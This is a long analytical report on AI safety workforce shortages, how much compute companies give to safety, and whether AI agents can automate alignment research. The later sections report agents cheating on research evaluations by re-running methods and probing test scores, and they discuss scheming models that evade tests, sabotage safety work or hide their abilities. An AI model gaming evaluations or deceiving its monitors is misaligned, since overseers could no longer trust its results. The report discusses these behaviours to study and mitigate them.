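Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who narrowly missed out. The programmes already have the scores, and they could find most people's later jobs online. Kidd objected to a different proposal, to choose at random among the best applicants, because a slightly weaker group would waste time the field may not have. A study of past applicants would delay nobody, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

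### Jobs that stay empty

Training programmes expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, about as many people as now work in the field. Some will attend more than one programme, and many won't find a job in AI safety. Yet organisations struggle to fill other kinds of position.

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, published what they had learned from hiring and from talking to about 30 leaders in the field. They reported that the hardest people to find were founders, programme managers, communications staff, senior operations staff and chiefs of staff. A research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies attracted hundreds of applicants, but often five or fewer were qualified, and sometimes none. About 20 programmes trained researchers, while seven trained people for other roles and produced around 300 fellows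 a year.

Kairos and Constellation had a reason to stress this shortage, because they were launching a programme to address it. Żurek also found that senior operations staff were scarce, and she argues that one good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several researchers. But she found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Much of what she read came from MATS and Coefficient Giving.

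Employers' requirements cause part of the shortage. Kairos and Constellation counted applicants as qualified only if they were strongly committed to the mission and already knew a good deal about AI safety. In another set of interviews, one organisation said it had hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety, learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. One commenter on Żurek's review noted that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades. Recruiting them would be much faster than training new graduates.

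Security specialists are harder to replace with generalists. Żurek cites an analysis that found nearly half the vacancies at AI companies on one specialist job board required information-security skills. Few programmes train people for this work, although Hobbhahn's plan depends on protecting model weights from theft.

The field may also be rejecting many people who would do well. Żurek found that many research programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and that some accept fewer people than they have room for. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the programme's 2,200 applicants had applied before. Selection is also unreliable. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues and later rated them again. The researcher had originally rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average".

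Admitting more people would help only if somebody could supervise them or they could soon work alone. MATS's interviewees said three months is often too short to tell who can work alone. Some suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let employers assess four or five times as many candidates.

### Competition for staff

AI companies compete with safety organisations for the same people and can pay far more. An advertisement on the job site Jack & Jill, *Head of Talent at BlueDot Impact*, offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a senior non-profit job in San Francisco. Some people Coefficient wants to hire as grantmakers could earn millions at an AI company.

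Raising pay across the field would cost a lot for each person it attracted. Suppose 2,000 people work in the field, and raising each person's pay by $200,000 a year attracts 400 more, who each cost $400,000 a year in pay and other expenses. The raises would cost $400 million a year and the new staff $160 million, for a total of $560 million, or $1.4 million per additional person. Philanthropists expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so they could afford this. Raising pay only for the jobs that are hardest to fill would cost much less.

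Higher pay at one safety organisation may also merely draw staff from another. The field gains more when the pay attracts someone from capability research or keeps someone who would otherwise have left safety work.

### Whether to work inside an AI company

Some safety work can be done only inside AI companies. MATS's interviewees gave the example of putting a safety method into a finished product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Their staff also have access to unreleased models and to far more computing power than most outside researchers have.

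In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asks safety-minded staff to quit. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources to do good with. But he argues that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that governments will regulate the companies in time. Bengio is recruiting for non-profits such as LawZero, which he founded to build AI that won't scheme. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

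Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR in August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people may replace them if they stop. Benton thinks outsiders won't support limits on AI progress while they can't see what happens inside the companies, and hopes independent assessments will change this.

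The best-known resignation of 2026 came from outside the safety teams. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Some leading employees who stayed at Anthropic openly agreed that the industry could be heading for disaster (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People can therefore support a public warning without resigning, at least at Anthropic.

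Speaking to outsiders may be riskier at OpenAI. In October 2026 it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation found they broke its rules on sensitive information, and said that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information, but if staff become afraid to talk to outside evaluators, they can do less to make the company safer from the inside.

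When a safety researcher moves from a company to a non-profit, the field doesn't grow, but more people may be able to enter it. If 100 experienced researchers moved and each supervised three newcomers, they would make room for 300. But the companies would lose 100 people, more than a quarter of the roughly 373 safety staff that Olson counted at four of them. The case for moving seems strongest for people who can evaluate models or train others from outside, and weakest for those who secure the weights or run the monitors, because those jobs can only be done inside the company.

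### Moving established scientists into the field

Established scientists could join the workforce faster than students, since many already know how to choose research questions and supervise others. Some are already moving into AI safety. Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA's latest course held doctorates or were working towards them, and participants' fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave other jobs to work on AI safety.

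Such people seem to learn the basics quickly. Over ARENA's five weeks, participants' average rating of their own skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken nearly ten weeks. But participants were rating themselves, on the last day, and the ratings don't show how soon anyone produced useful research.

The growth in conference papers is better evidence. The main machine-learning conferences accepted about ten times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2023, and most of the recent papers had no known link to the field's established organisations. The most likely explanation is that many people already working in machine learning turned to safety and published on it within three years.

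Some of them may have only relabelled their usual work, and the papers provide little evidence about scientists from other fields, who have more to learn. Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute for mathematicians, which will be an early test of how quickly they can contribute.

Professors who move into AI safety can bring their research groups with them. If 120 professors each brought a group of five, the field would gain 720 researchers, including the professors. That is more than the 600 technical workers counted in 2025, and MATS would need six rounds of its present size to train as many people. Most doctoral students are committed to existing projects, so the professors might need a year or more to redirect their groups, but their students would already have supervisors.

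## How much of their own research and computing AI companies should give to safety

A professor may need a year to redirect a research group to AI safety, but a frontier AI company can shift computing power much faster. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, customers and internal use. If AGI is only a few years away, the companies' budgets may be the quickest source of extra safety work.

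### What people have proposed

OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge amount of compute.

Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and former staff told reporters that it never received anything close to the 20 per cent OpenAI had pledged. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much compute the team used.

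Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20 per cent applied only to compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling every year. If a company's total computing power grew at that rate while it set aside a fixed amount for safety, equal to a fifth of its initial total, safety's share would fall from 20 per cent in the first year to 0.7 per cent in the fourth.

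A year after the pledge, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that training bigger models would not be enough to solve problems such as supervising very capable systems, and that more research might bring progress because few people had worked on these problems. They also argued that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

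These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't establish any particular fraction. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That third would also cover work outside this report's definition of AI safety, including research on bias and on defences against AI-run influence campaigns.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes the highest share. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, the government would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, and to publish the results of that research. This would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. The large customer share would let companies keep earning money, and the safety share is high because some safety research needs a lot of compute. The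 safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent and rise only if the rules worked.

Under this plan, safety would get five times as much compute as capability research. The plan is as much about slowing AI development as about funding safety. The same is true of Larsen and Dean's later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. IFP, an American think tank, proposes no fixed share. Under its proposal, companies would move compute and staff out of automated AI research only if that research crossed a danger threshold, and could then use both for safety or for customers.

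The percentages are hard to compare because some are shares of research and others are shares of all compute. If a company uses 60 per cent of its compute for research, a third of its research compute is 20 per cent of the total. That is between the AI Futures Project's starting figure of 5 per cent and its eventual 25 per cent.

### What companies actually give

Anthropic seems to be the only frontier company to have published safety's share of its compute. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). To reach a third, Anthropic would have to increase that share more than fivefold.

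The figure covers a single week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's total effort.

Even a small share of Anthropic's compute costs a lot. The company was spending about $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If 60 per cent of that went to research, as one estimate had it for 2025, then 6 per cent of the research compute would cost about $1.4 billion a year, not far below the $1.8 billion that philanthropists are expected to give to the whole field in 2026. This figure depends on Anthropic's own definition of safety, but it suggests that counts of grants and staff leave out a large part of what companies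 spend.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to publish a comparable figure. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai has no line for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but none of them measures the share of staff or compute that goes to safety. The index's survey includes questions about safety teams, but four of the nine companies, including xAI, didn't answer it. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

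Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute, and outside auditors to check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research would need such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like these from inside the company. Outside monitoring would make Anthropic's next estimate more credible, but it would still be the only company providing one.

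### Counting what companies publish

Outsiders without a company's internal figures can try to infer its priorities from its publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this in January, using the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, used each title to estimate the chances that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a title as safety if the chance of safety rounded up to one, then fitted a trend for each company.

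Safety's share had risen at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site, which the count left out. The author also acknowledges that the company may just have started to write more about its products. The sample is also small, with OpenAI's 59 posts spread over about ten years, so a few unusual titles can change the trend. Rounding causes further errors. If ten titles each have a 40 per cent chance of being about safety, about four probably are, but the method counts none.

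A bigger problem is that companies keep much of their best capability research secret, so their publications can overstate safety's share of their research. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes 80 per cent of the safety work but only 5 per cent of the rest. Safety is 10 per cent of its research but 64 per cent of its publications. If the company then published more of its capability work, safety's share of publications would fall even if the research itself hadn't changed. Google DeepMind's publications may instead understate safety's share, because it publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to its main language models.

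### Where more safety compute could come from

A company that gives more compute to safety must take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Gan's model starts with 50 per cent of compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to serving customers. It covers the 18 months from when AI can fully automate programming to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

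The rate of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, and it rises as the models become better researchers. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research therefore slows progress at any given moment by about 29 per cent. Because the company's total compute doubles every six months, the period ends only about four months later.

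Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Half of what researchers learn at the starting share needs no special compute, because they can learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, s:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Doubling safety's share to 10 per cent therefore makes researchers learn about a fifth faster, and quadrupling it makes them learn one and a half times as fast. What they learn lowers all later danger:

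danger each month = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model, and k is the danger of training a better one. Both depend on how capable the models are. The monthly danger adds up to a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's main case, H starts at 1.39, which means a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI.

A regulator then divides the compute to minimize that chance. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the service they would have received, or about two months' worth. No advance may arrive more than a year late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

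If all the extra compute comes from customers and safety's share stays constant, safety can get 14.8 per cent of all compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. The chance falls further, to 51 per cent, if safety's share starts at more than a third and drops back to 5 per cent about halfway to the final level of capability. This is because early safety knowledge reduces more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less by giving up compute while models are weaker.

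If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead, the same approach cuts it to 14 per cent. In both cases, early safety work removes just under half of H.

Customers could give up more, with these results:

| Value customers give up | Safety's share of compute, if constant | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance of catastrophe, more safety early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | Not applicable |
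| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31% | 30% |

The model can't determine the right share for safety, because that depends on the limits Gan chose for how much customers may lose. It does show diminishing returns. A constant share of 15 per cent instead of 5 removes 17 percentage points of risk, but a constant share of 46 per cent instead of 31 removes only 10.

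### The 63.5 per cent threshold

Taking compute from customers for safety research reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay advances. If the compute comes from capability research instead, better models arrive later, and so does the point when that research is finished and its compute can serve customers. In return, safety researchers get more time before each dangerous level of capability arrives.

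Gan compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, at the point where safety already has 14.8 per cent of compute. Moving a little more from capability research removes 25 per cent more danger than moving the same amount from customers. Capability research is therefore the better source unless taking compute from it reduces service by over 25 per cent more than taking the same amount from customers.

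Taking compute from capability research delays the end of that research, so customers wait longer for the compute it frees. If customers could use nearly all the freed compute, they would lose about 68 per cent more this way than by giving up compute directly, so it is better to take it from customers. If they could never use more than the 45 per cent of compute they started with, they would lose about 6 per cent less, so capability research is the better source. The two options are equally good if customers would receive 63.5 per cent of compute after capability research ends. Customers should give up the compute if their share would be higher than that, and capability research should give up some too if it would be lower.

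The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the value of extra service falls off more quickly, the threshold rises to 240 per cent, so capability research is always the cheaper source. If it falls off more slowly, the threshold drops to 43 per cent. Capability research is also always cheaper when it uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute, because losing a small part of such a large share causes little delay.

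Anthropic may already be past that point. Its accounts imply that at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, though the rest of the spending covers free users as well as research. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research in 2025, so the best source of extra safety compute may differ between companies.

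All the catastrophe figures rest on assumed risks. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed its uncertainty. In the same example, stricter regulation cuts the risk to 40 per cent, and Gan used that figure to set how productive safety research is. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well. If it is only a quarter as productive and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe starts at 98 per cent, because existing safety work achieves less. Nearly tripling safety's share then lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A company can't use Gan's results to justify a particular budget unless it has separate evidence that its safety research reduces risk.

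### Why a company may spend less than society would want

In Gan's model, a regulator decides how to divide the compute. A real company deciding for itself pays the whole cost of safety research but receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a safety project would cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. Based on Anthropic's stock-market launch value of about $1.5 trillion, the project would be worth about $150 million to the company. Its value to society would be $340 billion, counting only American lives at $10 million each. If the project cost $1 billion, Anthropic would lose money on it, even though the benefit to society would be hundreds of times the cost.

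Competition also discourages companies from giving more of their computing to safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that until researchers find ways to make AI reliably safe, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who will take that risk. Suppose two companies can each move some compute from capability research to safety, which would cost the company $4 billion in lost business and lower the shared risk by an amount worth $3 billion to each of them. A company that does this alone loses $1 billion, but if both do it, each gains $2 billion. Both would prefer that outcome, but neither has a financial reason to go first.

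Companies seem reluctant to slow down unless their rivals do too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). People who want their rivals to slow down with them have a good reason to ask a government for help. But signing was also an easy way to look responsible, since the letter didn't oblige any company to move compute to safety.

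A company could still profit from spending on safety. Businesses have little use for an AI agent that deletes files, invents figures or leaks private data, so more reliable models should attract more customers. Regulators can also punish a company whose model seems dangerous. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say the companies' chatbots encouraged. Bengio and colleagues want clearer legal liability for harm that developers could have foreseen and prevented, partly to give developers a reason to invest in safety.

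These rewards work best at preventing failures that customers and courts can see. A model that schemes only when nobody is checking looks just as reliable to a customer as an honest one. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody could sue it after human extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's grades fit this explanation. Seven of the nine companies scored higher on current harms, such as weak privacy or unsafe answers, than on preparing for existential risks. Anthropic, for example, got a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. The other two companies failed both. The two subjects have different indicators and one may be harder, so the grades don't prove that commercial incentives caused the gap. But market rewards seem unlikely to pay for enough of the work that would prevent a catastrophe.

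### What counts as safety research

Any required share also needs a definition of safety work, and much of that work improves products too. For example, a tool for finding hidden aims inside a model may also help engineers find out why it fails at programming. A legal minimum of 25 per cent would therefore give companies a strong reason to relabel product work as safety.

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capability research, because most research will probably mix the two and companies know far more than regulators about their own work. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they count towards the safety minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. For the same reason,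 companies would have little incentive to do more published safety research than the minimum.

Publishing all safety research could make it less useful. Experiments on a company's newest systems may reveal the most about future dangers, but the company won't want to expose how those systems work. The AI Futures Project would let outside auditors approve exceptions to publication. It would also start with a 5 per cent minimum for safety, so that companies would do little harm if they used that whole share for capabilities.

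Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, define capability research rather than safety research. Their definition is broad because they think it is much worse to miss work that speeds up AI progress than to include some that doesn't. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research. They allow exceptions for narrow safety work and some product development, but would drop them if auditors found them too hard to apply.

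A broad definition of capability research makes sense for limiting that research, since it is hard to evade. But it would be too harsh for measuring safety effort, because it would exclude useful work with commercial value. To measure safety effort, auditors could ask whether the company would have paid for the work even if it didn't care about catastrophe. It would probably have paid to make its models invent fewer facts, but not to test whether a model tries to sabotage its successor.

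Overlap with capability research can justify giving safety a larger share of compute. Gan considers a case in which safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as capability research does. Customers then lose less when compute moves to safety, because they still get some of the capability gains, and a regulator who knew this could set a larger safety share. In the main case, a regulator who had to set a fixed share without knowing about the overlap would leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than necessary. Not knowing how productive safety research is would do much less harm, because in Gan's model it hardly changes which share is best, even though it greatly changes how much risk remains.

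Auditors will also make mistakes, and safety's share may be too small to measure well. Dean and Larsen argue on the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that a company today devotes to safety and other non-capability research in their example. Auditors could then reliably tell whether such a company had raised that share to 25 per cent, but not whether it had doubled it to 8.

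## Whether AI systems can do the missing safety research

Extra compute does little for safety if there are too few researchers to use it. In 2023, OpenAI planned to use AI to make up for the shortage, and many people in the field now hope AI can do so shortly before AGI arrives or as it arrives. Anthropic argues in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that safety research will need this help to keep pace once AI begins to build itself.

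The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls the goal an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is less demanding than aligning a superintelligence, and people may be able to do it even if they could never align a superintelligence without help. They wouldn't have to hand over control after building it, since they could keep reviewing the research and step in when they found a problem.

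### How much work the money could buy

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran AI agents on an alignment problem for about $22 an hour each, including compute. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours, roughly what 23,000 people work in a year. The same sum would employ fewer than 1,700 people for a year at $600,000 each for pay and overheads. Even if an agent's hour were worth only a tenth of a researcher's, $1 billion would buy more research from agents than from people.

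Later money might buy more still. Suppose the amount of research a dollar buys grows by a fraction q each year. The simple rule for when saving beats spending becomes

(1 + r) × (1 + q) × (1 − h) > 1

where r is the return on investments and h is again the chance that AGI arrives within the year. If returns are 8.5 per cent and a dollar buys twice as much research each year, saving is better unless h is above 54 per cent. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, which implies a little over 20 per cent a year, would then favour saving.

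But h has to cover every way the money could come too late. AI may become good at safety research only a few months before the most dangerous systems arrive, and a funder could easily miss that period. The philosopher Will MacAskill favours saving money for an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's reply that later money will be "vastly less impactful", because people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. Mowshowitz overlooks a third possibility, that AI can do the research but nobody has set aside enough compute for it. His objection is stronger against saving money that could pay for preparation now.

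### What AI researchers can already do

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models decide which experiments to run. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. At least two of 24 human experts also attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

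Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half as much experimental compute as that standard to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

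TasteVal leaves out some of the hardest parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and gave the models a clear measure of success. When they withheld that measure on four tasks, the two models they tested became less than half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also found no truly new component in any experiment the models proposed, but they found none in the human experts' final submissions either.

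Wen and colleagues' agents worked on a problem closer to alignment, that of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

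In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, repeatedly training the model for about half an hour and then scoring it on several public tests. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and these methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

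For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of these faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

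In a test closer to what an alignment MVP would have to do, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

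AI is less impressive at deciding what to study. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked models which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, people still played a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. The agents Chen and colleagues studied didn't benefit from human ideas, but the researchers had already chosen the faults and the tests, which was arguably the harder part.

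### Why safety results are harder to trust

Capability researchers can usually tell whether a change worked by checking whether the model's score improved. If they are wrong, they can try again. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for a powerful system to fail, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how this could end in disaster even if no AI is scheming:

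1. A company trains its research agents to produce work that people approve of.
2. On questions that people judge badly, approval is a poor guide to truth, so the agents' remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
3. The company combines many such results into an assessment that its next model is safe.
4. It deploys that model, which then helps to assess its own successor.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

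Combining results is dangerous even if each one is sound. Suppose a scheming model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all ten about once in 10 million attempts. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and a scheming model would pass them all if that theory were wrong. If the theory has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the model has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all ten. Results from copies of the same agent are especially likely to share such a weakness.

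AI agents also cheat when they do research. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out the answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, which the human researchers had not foreseen. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but a scheming model might sabotage safety research or hide its ability to do it.

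The same labour also speeds up capability research, and probably by more. Suppose a dangerous system is two years away at the present pace, and AI then makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. The system arrives in 2.4 months, by which time safety researchers have done 7.2 months' worth of work at the old pace, 70 per cent less than the 24 months' worth they would have done without AI's help. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it shows that better AI researchers can shorten the time left for safety work.

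A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks safety research may always be at a disadvantage to capabilities research, however much effort goes into it. The commenter argues that companies can always measure capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, while assessing alignment depends on fallible human judgement.

### Ten times the output, the same checkers

Suppose a safety group has 20 people. Sixteen do research and produce 40 results a year, and the other four check ten results each. AI then raises the group's output to 400 results a year but doesn't make checking any faster. The group still has only 40 results a year that it can trust.

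It would do better to let AI do all the research and move the 16 researchers to checking. The group could then check 200 results a year, five times as many as before. But it can't get past that limit, because

trusted results = the smaller of (results produced) and (checkers × results each can check)

If AI raised output to 4,000 results a year, the group could still trust only 200. Checking took a fifth of its staff at the start, so even infinitely fast research couldn't make the group more than five times as productive.

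Managers might tell the 20 checkers to get through all 400 results by spending half as long on each. Suppose one result in ten is seriously wrong, and checkers miss 10 per cent of these errors at the normal pace and 30 per cent when they rush. The group would check twice as many results but miss 12 serious errors a year instead of 2. Later work would expose such errors in most fields, but in alignment a single missed error could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model.

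The limit matters much less when a computer can reject most of the results. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods for each fault, and the tests ranked them automatically, so a person only needs to study the best few. Each agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method before training, which makes a person's review quicker. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

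### Making more of the work checkable

Carlsmith's main reply to the problem of trust is that much alignment research resembles ordinary science. For example, people can settle by experiment whether a monitor catches deliberate sabotage. He would automate this kind of work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest, which includes predicting a model's behavior from philosophical argument. He also points out that other industries need to evaluate AI's work, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem, though they may solve it too late.

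One way to check a hard claim is to split it into easier ones. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides until the disagreement comes down to a single point that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another, and nobody has a good way to recombine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. Splitting a claim can still help, as long as people judge the parts better than the whole.

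Companies could also have AI systems from different companies check one another. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, so a single blind spot could have affected all three steps. A model from another company might notice what Claude missed. If two models each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, only 4 per cent will get past both. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may miss many of the same errors. If 15 per cent get past both, the second model has reduced the share missed only from 20 per cent to 15. Researchers can measure the overlap by planting known errors in a set of papers and counting how many get past every model.

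### What people should do first

If AI will soon run most of the experiments, people should concentrate now on what the AI will need. Wen and colleagues think the main obstacle in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents can't correct a fault in a model if nobody knows how to measure it. The evaluations also have to be varied. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked against a single evaluation, their methods didn't carry over to others.

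Good tests needn't take long to build. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their tasks took about 30 hours to design and implement, so 15 people could make a thousand of them in a year. Tests for scheming would take much longer, because a capable model may recognise them. Researchers also need problems with known answers so they can practise checking an agent's work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects too recent to be in a model's training data and seeing whether the agent reaches the right conclusion.

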